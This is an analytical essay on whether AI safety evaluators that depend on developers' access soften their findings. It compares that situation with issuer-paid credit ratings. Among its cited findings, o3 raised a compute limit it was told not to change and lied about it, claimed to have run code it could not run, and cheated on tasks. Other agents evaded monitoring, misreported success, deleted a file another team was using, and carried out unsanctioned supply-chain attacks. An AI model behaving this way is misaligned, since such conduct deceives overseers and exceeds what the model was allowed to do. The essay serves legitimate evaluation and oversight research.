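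OpenAI also gave feedback beyond redactions, and in response METR made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. This differs from the GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reports, where METR's assurances specifically covered tone. Edits to emphasis and tone can soften a finding without changing any facts. They can also correct an exaggeration, and OpenAI's staff knew the systems well enough to spot one. METR did not publish examples of the wording before and after, so outsiders cannot tell whether the edits softened findings or corrected exaggerations.

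In a footnote, METR wrote that it had been "consciously aware" that its work might discourage developers from bringing in outside researchers after serious incidents. This awareness affected judgment calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR said it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions despite these trade-offs.

The motive is partly public-spirited, because a developer that regretted inviting METR might refuse every other investigator too, and the public would learn less about the next incident. But a finding softened for this reason misleads the reader just as much as one softened for METR's own benefit. It also fits the definition of softening reasonably well, since METR feared losing future access, even if some of that access would have gone to other investigators.

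Readers have good reason to dispute the word "independent" in the report's title. OpenAI chose the period, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public details, and the investigators admit they were thinking about how developers would react. The team also did not see OpenAI's own account of the incident before publication, and checking that account was out of scope. But METR took no fee and openly criticised the data it received. Its first private report raised questions about how OpenAI had built the datasets, and its second noted that they were incomplete. OpenAI invited the team back after each report, which gave METR a more comprehensive set of transcripts. The published report also included serious findings, such as that about 700 agents joined the attack.

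A month later, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, addressed the general problem in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outsiders can evaluate them, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra thought the Hugging Face report had come fairly close to this ideal, and told careful readers that "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". That may be true of the evidence in the report, but it is harder to accept for the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR analysed, largely using AI agents it described as often unreliable. As Cotra acknowledged, METR also did not publish its prompts or code. METR says it reached its conclusions independently, but it did not have independent control over what evidence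 the public could see.

### Redactions in the Anthropic assessment

The November 2026 assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research is the clearest example of a report whose main conclusion readers cannot check. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and the rest only loosely supports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that the main benchmark analysis put recent progress at 1.9 times its former pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

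METR had other evidence for choosing a figure near two, but some of it is not public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's team was not unanimous, and that METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the same commercial grounds as the company. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, although METR got more access than it expected.

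The redactions may have made the public report milder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the prospect of recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), thinks METR was implying that the redacted material made a stronger case. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. Without it, readers cannot assess METR's conclusion that it saw no bottleneck that would do so. However, METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, so it is hard to be confident that the full report would be more alarming.

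Mowshowitz also quotes Cotra, a METR employee who had not worked on the assessment but had read the report. It seemed to Cotra that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, was more cautious, calling it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed an early warning threshold. This difference is weak evidence of softening, because the review concerned July's models while the assessment ran until late October, and because an organisation has to find wording that its whole team can accept.

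### Criticism that METR published anyway

METR has also published findings that a timid evaluator would have avoided. On 8 May 2026 it released a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

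METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered too small, too coarse in its questions and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one, and that its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so create risk, before fully automating it.

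METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It explained that it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It changed its answer because of later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR opened its assessment by saying the evidence was inadequate, though it could easily have softened the review by opening with the agreement and recommending a larger survey next time.

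METR published an updated review at the same time, covering changes that it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It advised readers to use the original review, which judged the report as METR had first received it, and listed the differences between the two reviews in an appendix. A developer that reads a critical review before publication can fix the faults it identifies, which makes the developer's report more accurate. But if METR had published only the updated review, readers might not have learned how weak Anthropic's first version was.

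The November review was also critical. METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but not that they were clearly below the early warning threshold. Brinsa describes a related disagreement about wording. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it said that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR had used its access to show that a developer's public statement was milder than its private one. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's work, but apparently did not redact this.

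METR has been less critical of Anthropic's redactions. In October 2025 METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage by AI, and judged the redactions justified on balance. By March 2026 METR had four explicit criteria: the general scope of the redactions, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of its substantive disagreements with the report. It again broadly sided with Anthropic. These verdicts may well be right, but readers are less able to check them than any other part of METR's work.

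METR kept its access to Anthropic after its criticism in May. Anthropic let METR begin the research assessment in August, and when it announced METR's employee-like access in October, it cited their earlier work together on Anthropic's risk reports. This is fairly good evidence that an evaluator can tell a developer its evidence is inadequate and still keep its access, at least when the evaluator agrees that the risk is low. There is no comparable example yet of METR telling a partner that a model was too dangerous to use.

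### What an admission of restraint establishes

METR's admissions are credible because critics can use them against it. They establish that concern for future access affected at least some decisions in the May and August reports, but not how much. "Judgment calls" could refer to a few adjectives or to a finding that would have made headlines, and METR has not given examples.

METR's assurances don't fill this gap either. METR says that it stands by its claims and conclusions, but a report can leave out something important even if every claim in it is correct. Its assurance about GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI's review had not changed the conclusions or tone, covers only what happened after OpenAI saw the draft. An evaluator that had written cautiously from the start to avoid an argument could truthfully say the same thing. A developer may also need to request fewer changes as it and the evaluator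 get to know each other better.

An admission may also benefit the evaluator by building a reputation for honesty and providing some cover if an omission comes to light later. Admissions also become less informative with repetition. METR began both the May and the August admissions with the same sentence about needing strong working relationships with companies, and ended both by standing by its claims. If the wording becomes standard, readers will not be able to tell a report that involved much restraint from one that involved little.

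The most useful disclosures are specific. METR's footnote on gpt-oss gives the subject of the deleted passage, who asked for the deletion and why, so a journalist or a former employee with the earlier draft would know where to look. The curly brackets in the Hugging Face report show which quotations are missing. METR also admitted that it avoided unflattering claims "in some cases", but it did not identify the claims, so nobody can follow up on them.

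A reader could also look for restraint by comparing these reports with ones that METR wrote without a developer's help, but there are few. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks twelve as partnerships with the company. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, so none of them independently evaluates a partner's model.

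### Apollo and the government institutes

Apollo's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI allows Apollo to publish statements like METR's about the effect of redactions. But this right applies to future reports, and is not evidence of whether a developer changed any of Apollo's earlier reports or whether Apollo has ever dropped a claim for the sake of a relationship.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had been unable to properly test whether GPT-5.5's final configuration was effective. The outlet argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This disclosure is useful, but it concerns a limit on what the institute could find out, whereas METR's admissions concern what an evaluator chose to do with information it already had.

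Evaluators that have admitted less than METR may be holding back just as much. As an invented example, suppose that six out of ten evaluators hold something back to protect their access, and that two of the six admit it. Of the eight that stay silent, four are holding something back, so an evaluator's silence should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that it is holding back only from 60% to 50%. Silence is weak evidence of candour whenever most evaluators that hold back say nothing about it. If readers trusted METR less than its quieter peers because of its footnotes, METR would also have a reason to stop writing them.

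## Comparing access-dependent and unaffiliated testers on the same model

When an evaluator's own disclosures leave open how much it held back, an outsider can look for a second tester with less to lose. If an access-dependent evaluator describes a model's cheating as rare, and an unaffiliated tester catches the same model cheating in a third of its tasks, the evaluator's report looks suspicious. That inference has four premises:

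1. Both testers examined the same model.
2. They asked the same question about it.
3. They had comparable means of finding the answer.
4. They differed mainly in whether they needed the developer's cooperation in future.

If all four hold, the milder report suggests that its evaluator softened or withheld findings. At least one usually fails, which can make an evaluator look better or worse than it deserves.

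### Innocent reasons for two testers to disagree

Two testers can evaluate different versions of a model under the same name. Developers keep training a model until shortly before release, and evaluators often receive earlier versions. In 2025 Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in its system card and said it had largely fixed the problem in the released version. An unaffiliated tester who bought access to the released version would probably have written a milder report than Apollo's, and both reports would have been accurate.

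The same model can also behave differently with its safeguards on or off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its latest hacking tests on OpenAI's models with the cyber safeguards disabled, which members of the public cannot do. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that safeguards on a released model can hide its real capabilities, and that limits on how fast customers may send queries can leave a tester with too few results for reliable statistics.

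How often a model cheats depends on the tasks and on what counts as cheating, so testers who seem to be asking the same question may be asking different ones. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that a pre-release version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. An evaluator that reported only the HCAST figure and a critic who reported only that RE-Bench task would seem to disagree sharply about o3, although both would be accurate.

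Access-dependent and unaffiliated testers have different resources, which Charnock and colleagues divide into depth of access to the model, information from the developer, and time allowed. An access-dependent evaluator usually has deeper access and more information but may have much less time. Apollo and AISI each had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas an unaffiliated tester can spend months on a released model. Testers also differ in skill. A model given good tools, clear instructions and several attempts will often succeed at tasks that it fails in a simple setup, so a less capable tester may wrongly report that a dangerous ability is absent.

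Deeper access should, if anything, turn up more problems, so an evaluator could find twice as many problems as an unaffiliated tester, leave out half of them, and publish a report that looks equally severe. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator was candid. Charnock and colleagues add that better access can also correct false alarms, so an evaluator whose report is milder than an unaffiliated tester's may simply know more.

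The remaining premise, that the testers differ mainly in dependence, fails because unaffiliated testers have their own interests. An alarming result brings them attention, and brings some of them donations or customers. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on catastrophic risk from AI. Funders who expect catastrophe might reward alarming findings, just as developers might reward reassuring ones. Bak-Coleman also notes that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, so agreement between those two organisations is not entirely independent.

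An unaffiliated tester may also have something to lose. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or losing their access. They treat an evaluator as controlling its resources only if a provider cannot withdraw them at will, and they count free credits from a provider as partial control. By that test, a tester with an ordinary paid account has less control than one who has downloaded a model's weights, because a company can close an account but cannot take back downloaded weights.

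Published standards don't sort testers into the two groups either. AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, including a conflict-of-interest policy. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard cannot address how the prospect of future access influences present findings. An evaluator could fully comply with AEF-1 and still worry about whether the developer will invite it back.

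### A difference-in-differences design

The outsider can reduce some of these problems by first comparing each tester with itself. One tester may always write more severely than another, and some models are more dangerous than others. A difference-in-differences design removes both effects, so the outsider can check whether a tester is unusually mild specifically where its access is at stake.

The comparison needs two testers and two groups of models. The access-dependent evaluator wants future access from the developers of one group but not from those of the other. The unaffiliated tester tests both groups and wants nothing from any developer. Readers who don't know who wrote each report then score its severity from 0 (nothing of concern) to 10 (the developer should withdraw the model). The table shows invented average scores.

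| Tester | Evaluator's access at stake | Evaluator's access not at stake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-dependent evaluator | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Unaffiliated tester | 7.5 | 5.5 | +2.0 |
| Gap between them | −2.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

Someone who looked only at the models where access was at stake would see a gap of 2.5 points and might blame all of it on softening. But the evaluator is also one point milder about models whose developers it has no reason to please, so that much is probably house style. The estimate of softening is what remains:

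(5.0 − 4.5) − (7.5 − 5.5) = −1.5

This works because everything except softening cancels out. We can model each score as the tester's habitual severity (h) plus the true severity of the group of models (m), minus any softening (s). We assume softening occurs only when the access-dependent evaluator writes about models where its access is at stake (group 1), and not when it writes about the others (group 2). The evaluator's score for group 1 minus its score for group 2 is then (h + m₁ − s) − (h + m₂), or m₁ − m₂ − s. The unaffiliated tester's habitual severity also cancels, so its difference is m₁ − m₂. Subtracting that from the evaluator's difference leaves −s.

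The calculation assumes that, without softening, the gap between the two testers would have been the same for both groups. There are good reasons to doubt this. If unaffiliated testers exaggerate most about famous American models, because those findings get the most coverage, their scores for the at-stake group are too high. An exaggeration of 1.5 points would produce the whole result without any softening. The evaluator may also have deeper access to its partners' models and so find more there. If that access should have raised its scores by a point, the true softening is 2.5 points, and the calculation underestimates it by a point.

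The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose each average comes from ten reports and individual scores have a standard deviation of 2. If the scores are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the estimate of −1.5 runs from about −4.0 to +1.0, a range that includes no softening and even some exaggeration by the evaluator. For an estimate of this size, it would take about 28 reports in each of the four groups for the interval to exclude zero. Fewer would be needed if both testers scored the same models, because much of the variation comes from differences between models. Researchers have made similar comparisons of credit rating agencies, which have issued far more ratings than AI evaluators have written reports.

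This design also covers only what testers publish. An evaluator that abandoned its most damaging evaluation would look more candid than one that published a softened version, because the abandoned evaluation would not be scored.

### What METR's partnership labels can show

METR's list of fifteen evaluations allows a simpler version of the test within one organisation, because METR labels each report either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Scoring every report for severity and comparing the two groups would avoid the differences in skill, style and funding between testers. If the reports without company involvement were clearly more severe than partnership reports on comparable models, that would be a reason to scrutinise METR more closely.

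The available reports cannot show such a pattern. The three reports without company involvement cover DeepSeek and Qwen models and appeared between February and June 2025, while every partnership report concerns OpenAI or Anthropic. Company involvement therefore coincides exactly with the developer's country, and any difference in tone might reflect how METR, or its readers, regard Chinese developers.

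The models also differ in capability, which confounds the comparison. In June 2025 METR judged DeepSeek's latest models to be about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. Weaker models give METR less to worry about, so its reports on DeepSeek could easily be milder than its reports on OpenAI even if it softened every OpenAI report. Access differs too, in an unexpected direction, because DeepSeek-R1 shows its reasoning to anyone who uses it, while METR had no raw reasoning traces for OpenAI's models until GPT-5.

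With twelve reports in one group, three in the other, and the same spread of scores as before, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points either way. The comparison is weaker still because four of the partnership reports are later than any report in the other group, and METR's methods and the models changed a good deal over that time.

A new METR report on an OpenAI model, produced without OpenAI's involvement, would be of limited help. METR's incentive comes from wanting to work with OpenAI again, and it would still want that after testing a released model with its own money. A better natural experiment would be a developer that permanently ended its relationship with METR, or a new partner whose models METR had already tested. An outsider could then compare METR's reports on the same company's models before and after the change.

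The list may also be incomplete, so an outsider cannot treat it as a record of every model METR has examined. METR names xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens, but none of the fifteen reports is about an xAI model. This does not necessarily mean that METR has an unpublished finding, because it uses such access for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

### OpenAI's o3 in April 2025

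METR, Apollo and Transluce all reported on OpenAI's o3 at its launch in April 2025, but all three were access-dependent, so their reports don't allow a matched comparison with an unaffiliated tester. Transluce had tested a pre-release version that ordinary customers couldn't use, though it might be mistaken for unaffiliated because it published its findings itself and they embarrassed OpenAI.

METR, Apollo and Transluce also tested o3 for different things. METR measured how well it could complete long software and research tasks, and estimated its time horizon at about an hour and a half. It found that o3 sometimes cheated in sophisticated ways. Apollo looked for deception in staged situations. In one, o3 and the smaller o4-mini had a limit of 100 computing credits and were told not to change it, but they raised it to 500 and lied about it. In another, they promised not to use a certain tool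 and then used it. Transluce studied truthfulness in conversation. It found that o3 often claimed to have run code that it had no means of running, and made up elaborate excuses when challenged, including that it had run the code on its own laptop.

All three testers reported that o3 behaved dishonestly in some way, and none was noticeably milder than the others. OpenAI published Apollo's findings in its own system card, where it had the most control over the wording. The examples there show that Apollo could report deception through OpenAI. But outsiders don't have a longer version from Apollo to compare with that text, so they can't tell whether Apollo reported everything it found.

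TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR's complaint that it evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time", with only simple agent software around the model, and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance. If a later, unaffiliated tester had found greater abilities in o3, METR's lack of time would have explained the gap at least as well as its dependence on OpenAI. METR was right to disclose this limitation before any such comparison was made.

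Two months later METR published the detailed cheating figures, including the RE-Bench task on which o3 cheated every time. In that task, a model has to speed up a program for further training an AI model, without changing the result. METR has released a public version of its tasks, and a writer on the blog of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tried to repeat the finding with the version of o3 that OpenAI sells. This is close to a comparison with an unaffiliated tester on one question. It can only test whether METR exaggerated, because the true rate can't be higher than the 100% METR reported. Even a lower rate on the released model wouldn't prove exaggeration, since OpenAI might have improved o3 after METR tested it.

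Transluce's finances make it even harder to classify. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. It received nothing from either company and had carried out no paid evaluations. A reader might suspect Transluce of being harder on OpenAI because it received more money from Anthropic's staff. One report on one OpenAI model cannot support or rule out that suspicion, and a fair test would need Transluce's findings on Claude from the same period.

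### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results in parallel that August. Neither needed the other as a customer or a source of prestige, so they seem less likely than a small nonprofit to soften a finding. But they were not unaffiliated, because each let the other test with some external safeguards relaxed, and each knew the other was about to publish a report on its models.

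Anthropic tested OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for flattery of users, help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine oversight. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. All the models from both companies except o3 flattered users to some degree.

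OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models did well at following the developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones, but were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

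Anthropic and OpenAI each also ran their tests on their own models, so this comes closer to a difference-in-differences design than the o3 reports do. One could compare how each company rated its own models and its rival's, and check whether the two companies' ratings agreed. If they disagreed widely, with each rating the other's models worse, that would suggest rivalry. The published results show no simple pattern of that kind, since Anthropic praised o3 and OpenAI reported strengths in Claude.

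But the two companies used different tests, so their results can't be compared directly. A company's own models may also do well on its tests because it trained them using similar ones. Even a perfect version of this exercise would mainly measure favouritism towards one's own products rather than fear of losing access. Both reports contained criticism, but without a third tester running the same tests, nobody can tell whether politeness between rivals led either company to leave out any criticism.

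Even a much larger company can lose general access to a rival's models in a dispute about something other than safety testing. In early August, before the results appeared, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow safety testing.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The most recent candidate for an unaffiliated comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan opened in December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the check on a task without properly doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, averaged over 25 scenarios.

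Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and its predecessor Opus 5 scored 14.1%, so a tester who had the older model would have reported more than three times as much cheating. Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%, did worst.

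Gray Swan is hard to classify, but it is not an unaffiliated tester. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building more benchmarks with Nvidia. Its co-founder Zico Kolter leads OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). A good score from Gray Swan for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore reflects well on Kolter's committee.

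Its results don't look like simple favouritism. Anthropic's newest models came just behind OpenAI's, and Google's did best on another benchmark, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Given 15 attempts, attackers had a 94.3% chance of getting past a model from Nvidia, a Gray Swan partner. A tester that favoured all its business contacts would have withheld that figure. The results don't rule out smaller choices in OpenAI's favour, such as which scenarios to include.

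Other testers have published cheating rates, but for other models and tasks. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts to break the rules in hacking exercises that require the model to find a hidden string of characters. Every model AISI analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Zhang's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) covers 8,600 real coding sessions studied for Transluce. It reports severe evasion of monitoring and severe misreporting of success, each in around 2% of sessions.

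| Tester | Model | What the tester counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3, before release | Cheating on HCAST software tasks | 0.7% |
| METR | o3, before release | Cheating on one RE-Bench task | 100% |
| AISI | GPT-5.4 | Attempted cheating in hacking exercises | 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | Claude Opus 5.5 | Cheating on ordinary agent tasks | 4.1% |
| Zhang | Various coding agents | Severe evasion of monitoring in real use | About 2% |

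System cards add another kind of measurement. Anthropic, for example, has given its models coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly and counted how often they cheat. Models are prone to cheat on such tasks, as AISI discovered when it misconfigured an exercise and made it unsolvable. The model tried to cheat so persistently that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. A high cheating rate on impossible tasks in a system card and a low rate on ordinary tasks from Gray Swan can therefore both be accurate, and the difference doesn't suggest that either party softened its findings.

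Claude Opus 5.5 is the most promising model for a matched comparison, because METR evaluated it in partnership with Anthropic in September 2026 and Gray Swan has also tested it. Even so, Gray Swan's confidence interval for the model is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%. If an access-dependent evaluator ran the same scenarios and reported 2%, half of Gray Swan's figure, the difference could be due to chance. The comparison would reveal only a drastic understatement.

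Detection methods add further error. AISI used a language model to look for cheating and treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. It also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave them out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating.

Tests of OpenAI's Astra models provide one contrast that goes against the theory. In September 2026 AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model carried out such attacks, which reach a target through software or services the target relies on, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation for this work and still published a blunt and unwelcome finding, while Gray Swan, which needed much less from OpenAI, ranked the successor model best of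 twenty.

That contrast doesn't clear AISI of softening in general, because differences in models, tasks and access can explain it, as they can the gaps in the other comparisons here. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model. AISI had switched off the classifiers that block unauthorised attacks, and it simulated cyber evaluations to see whether the model would go beyond its permitted targets. Gray Swan gave the later model more ordinary work.

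Better tests could remove some of those differences. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into an established set of coding tasks, so that a program can identify those cheats without a human reader or another model. The tasks and the agents' transcripts are public. If an access-dependent evaluator and an unaffiliated tester both ran the tasks on the same released model, with the same settings and enough repetitions, the evaluator would find it hard to justify reporting a lower rate of cheating. But an evaluator that understated a number anyone can check would risk being caught. It can much more easily soften what it learns from unreleased models, raw reasoning traces and conversations with staff, because an unaffiliated tester has no access to these for comparison.

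## What credit ratings show about raters paid by those they rate

Credit rating agencies face much the same conflict of interest as access-dependent evaluators, and economists have far more data on it. An agency such as Standard & Poor's (S&P) or Moody's judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. A borrower that dislikes its rating can take its next bond to another agency. The agencies risk losing fees rather than access, so the size of any bias may be different for AI evaluators, but the same methods might detect it.

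### Ratings and who pays for them

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. S&P's ratings run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB and lower letters to D, for default. Pluses and minuses divide most letters into smaller steps, called notches. Bonds rated BBB- or higher are investment grade, and many institutions face limits on holding bonds rated lower.

Some loan contracts tie the interest rate directly to the borrower's credit rating. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) describes a $2.25 billion credit facility that Walt Disney arranged in 2005. A cut in its S&P rating from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further cut to A- would have added a hundredth of a percentage point of interest, or up to $225,000 a year. The median cost of a downgrade in the paper's sample was $520,000 a year. An agency that downgrades such a company costs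 its own client money, and can estimate how much.

Under the issuer-pays model, the company that issues a bond pays the agency, which usually publishes the rating for everyone. Under the investor-pays model, investors subscribe to an agency's ratings. Egan-Jones and Rapid Ratings are the investor-paid agencies that appear most often in the research. Investor-paid agencies are the exception. Issuers provided about 90% of Moody's revenue in the early 2000s (Zhao, 2007), and the GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the agencies recognised by regulators still mainly charged issuers in 2012. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) offers one explanation, based on a theoretical model in which investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but don't become dominant because other investors benefit without paying.

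### Why bias in ratings is measurable

A single generous credit rating is no easier to interpret than a single mild report on an AI model. But agencies have rated thousands of bonds on ordered scales, so researchers can convert the ratings into numbers and average them. Two agencies often rate the same bond, so researchers can compare the two ratings without first deciding how risky the bond was.

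Two raters' grades can be compared directly only if their scales mean roughly the same thing. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* (Badoer, Demiroglu and James, 2019) compares S&P with Egan-Jones because both use the same letters, define them in the same way and base them on the probability of default. It does not treat Moody's ratings as directly comparable because Moody's also considers how much investors would lose in a default.

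Researchers can check ratings against later defaults without relying on any agency's opinion. Suppose an agency's past record implies that 2% of companies with a certain rating will default within a given period. If 40 out of 1,000 default instead of the expected 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, as long as the defaults are independent. In practice, defaults cluster in recessions, so researchers need data from both good and bad years.

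### S&P's switch in 1974

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to test whether issuer payment raised S&P's ratings. According to their 2011 summary of the study, they compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

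| Bonds issued | Who paid S&P | Who paid Moody's | S&P's ratings compared with Moody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1971 until the switch | Investors | Issuers | Lower |
| From the switch until 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No difference detected |

This is a difference-in-differences design like the one for AI testers, with Moody's as the comparison. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20% of a rating category. If that rise closed the gap exactly, S&P had previously rated bonds about 0.2 of a category below Moody's. Writing S and M for the two agencies' average ratings, with higher numbers for safer bonds, the estimate is:

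(S after − M after) − (S before − M before) = 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2

The subtraction removes any lasting difference in strictness and any change in the economy that affected both agencies' ratings equally. It works even if Moody's was biased. Issuers paid Moody's throughout, so it may have inflated its ratings in both periods, but its incentives stayed roughly constant while S&P's changed. An outsider could use the same method to compare two access-dependent evaluators if only one of them gained secure access on a known date.

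An average rise of 0.2 categories is equivalent to S&P rating one bond in five a full category higher and the other four as before. The rise lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a typical bond of about $51 million. The effect was modest, and nobody could have seen it in an individual rating.

The best reason to think the payments raised S&P's ratings is that the ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees, where the agency had more to earn, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had just adopted a more lenient method in 1974, the ratings of other bonds should have risen as well. US regulators also began to rely more on ratings in the mid-1970s, which made a good rating more valuable, but that change affected Moody's too.

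Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, accepts that ratings rose but disputes the reason. He argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more non-public information, and tests this with a difference-in-differences design covering both agencies' switches to issuer payment. Issuer-paid agencies' more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. After the switch, their default predictions also became more accurate and timely relative to those of investor-paid agencies.

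Bonsall's results suggest that inflation doesn't explain the whole rise in ratings, but it could still explain part of it. An agency could use private information to make most of its ratings more accurate and still rate its best clients too favorably. An AI evaluator's access creates the same difficulty, because a favorable report could reflect what the evaluator learned through that access, leniency toward the developer, or both.

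### Moody's against a rater paid by subscribers

Payment from issuers could also lead agencies to delay bad news. Andreas Milidonis, a finance researcher, recounts the common complaint that the three largest issuer-paid agencies kept companies at investment grade until days before those companies failed. Enron and Lehman Brothers are the usual examples. But famous failures are a biased sample, because the companies that the agencies were right not to downgrade get little attention.

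*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) makes a more systematic comparison between Moody's and Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's ratings changed less often but were slower to identify default risk. Moody's still lagged behind Rapid Ratings after Cornaggia and Cornaggia controlled for its aversion to volatile ratings, so a preference for stability, which would be an innocent reason, doesn't fully explain the delay.

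They also compared accuracy ratios, which measure how well a rater ranks companies by risk. The ratio is calculated from every pair of one company that later defaulted and one that did not. If a rater ranked the defaulter as riskier in 80% of the pairs and as safer in the other 20%, its accuracy ratio would be 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. A perfect ranking would give 1, and random guesses would average 0. Rapid Ratings had a higher accuracy ratio than Moody's.

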